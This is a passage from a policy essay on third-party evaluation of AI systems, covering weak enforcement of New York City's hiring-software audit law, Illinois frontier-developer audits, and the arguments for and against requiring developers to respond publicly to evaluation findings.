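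The department also relied mainly on complaints, and received only two in about two years. When the Comptroller's auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring software, staff misdirected 75% of them. Complaints would be a poor way to enforce this law even if the helpline worked perfectly, because job applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know an employer used.

CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) concludes that the law was apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. But nobody knows how many employers the law covers, so it is hard to tell whether it changed a few employers' behaviour a lot.

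Illinois should have less trouble with this because large frontier developers must file a yearly disclosure statement from 2027, a year before the audits begin. The state will therefore have a list of the companies that must be audited. A developer could still wrongly claim to be below the revenue or computing threshold, but few companies could plausibly be above both, and all of them are well known. New York City could get a similar list by requiring employers that use hiring software to state why they consider it exempt.

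### The case for a duty to respond

The main argument for requiring companies to respond to evaluation findings is that voluntary follow-through leaves little public evidence. The Belfer Center found that companies had documented a specific response to 14% of significant findings. Companies may have fixed many of the others privately, and requiring a reply would show how many.

Such a duty would also help careful developers. A developer that delays a release to fix a flaw may lose customers to a rival that leaves a similar flaw open. If both had to disclose in general terms what they did about the flaws, customers could take that into account, and the careful developer would lose fewer of them.

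A developer with a duty to respond to findings could still refuse to act on them and give its reasons, as aircraft manufacturers can. If it agreed to act, public tracking would show whether it did. A regulator could require fixes only for the most severe findings, where it has good evidence of the danger.

### The case against one

The first objection is cost, but replying and retesting seem affordable for companies with revenue above $500 million. The Belfer Center counted 179 significant findings in published reports over about three and a half years, roughly 51 a year. If each retest took 10 staff-days on average, a year's retests would take about 510 staff-days, the work of two or three people. Private findings would add to this, perhaps by a lot. Fixes could cost far more, particularly if a developer had to retrain a model or postpone its release, which is a good reason not to make every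 recommendation compulsory.

Giving findings legal consequences would also burden evaluators. Developers would have more reason to dispute findings, and a nonprofit with a few staff may need lawyers to defend its work. It might respond by publishing fewer findings.

Premature standards are a more serious problem. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, acknowledges that AI evaluation isn't yet a rigorous science. A law that names a particular test could make companies keep running it after it no longer suits newer models. If the law also required a fix for every failure, developers would waste effort on false alarms. The report still recommends third-party evaluation, with legal protection for the evaluators. It also warns that early policy choices are hard to undo, which is a reason for care about both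 waiting and acting. A duty to reply avoids most of the difficulty because it doesn't prescribe a test. If the evaluation was flawed, the developer can explain why in its reply.

The register could do harm if it included working attacks or identified a weakness before the developer had repaired it. An entry that gives only a finding's status reveals little, but an unusually specific one could help attackers. A regulator could delay such entries and publish only totals in the meantime. The regulator should see the full findings, which Illinois law doesn't guarantee, because otherwise a developer could use redactions to hide failures that are embarrassing but not dangerous.

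Written replies could also become evidence in lawsuits. A developer that admits it knows about a flaw and then doesn't fix it is in a worse legal position than one that never commissioned the test. Where testing is voluntary, this could lead developers to commission less of it. The problem is smaller where the law requires testing, so a duty to respond works better alongside a duty to evaluate.

The hardest objection to answer is that stronger consequences put more pressure on evaluators to soften their findings. If a "serious" label triggers a compulsory fix and a public entry, a developer will push for "moderate", and an evaluator that wants access to the next model may agree. Gujarat's auditors faced this kind of pressure, and their readings clustered just below the legal limit. The response rate could then rise while evaluators reported less honestly. A duty to respond could still work,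 because auditors under Gujarat's reformed system reported much more honestly even though violations still had consequences. But if a law attached stronger consequences to findings and left developers to choose and pay their evaluators, the findings could easily become less reliable.
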